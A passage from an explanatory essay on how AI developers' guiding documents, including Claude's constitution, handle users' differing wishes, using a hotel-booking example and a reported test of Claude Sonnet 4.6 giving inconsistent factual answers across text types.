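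Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, so the constitution also suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and ask which way of responding would be best overall. This lets an agent confined to one context take other principals into account. It works best when those principals send similar messages. The three hotel customers were choosing between different pairs of hotels, so an agent could find the best policy for each kind of request and still make bookings that form a cycle.

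Both companies want their models to follow each user's reasonable wishes, which differ, so neither document requires a single ranking of hotels. The companies do want honesty, care for the people affected and similar values to stay constant, and those would apply more to Hana and Ivo's $300 than to a choice between two decent rooms.

Both documents describe the developer's aims, and a model can fall short of them. In tests by Trhlik and colleagues, even Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed its choice of which country had the higher life expectancy depending on the kind of text it was writing.
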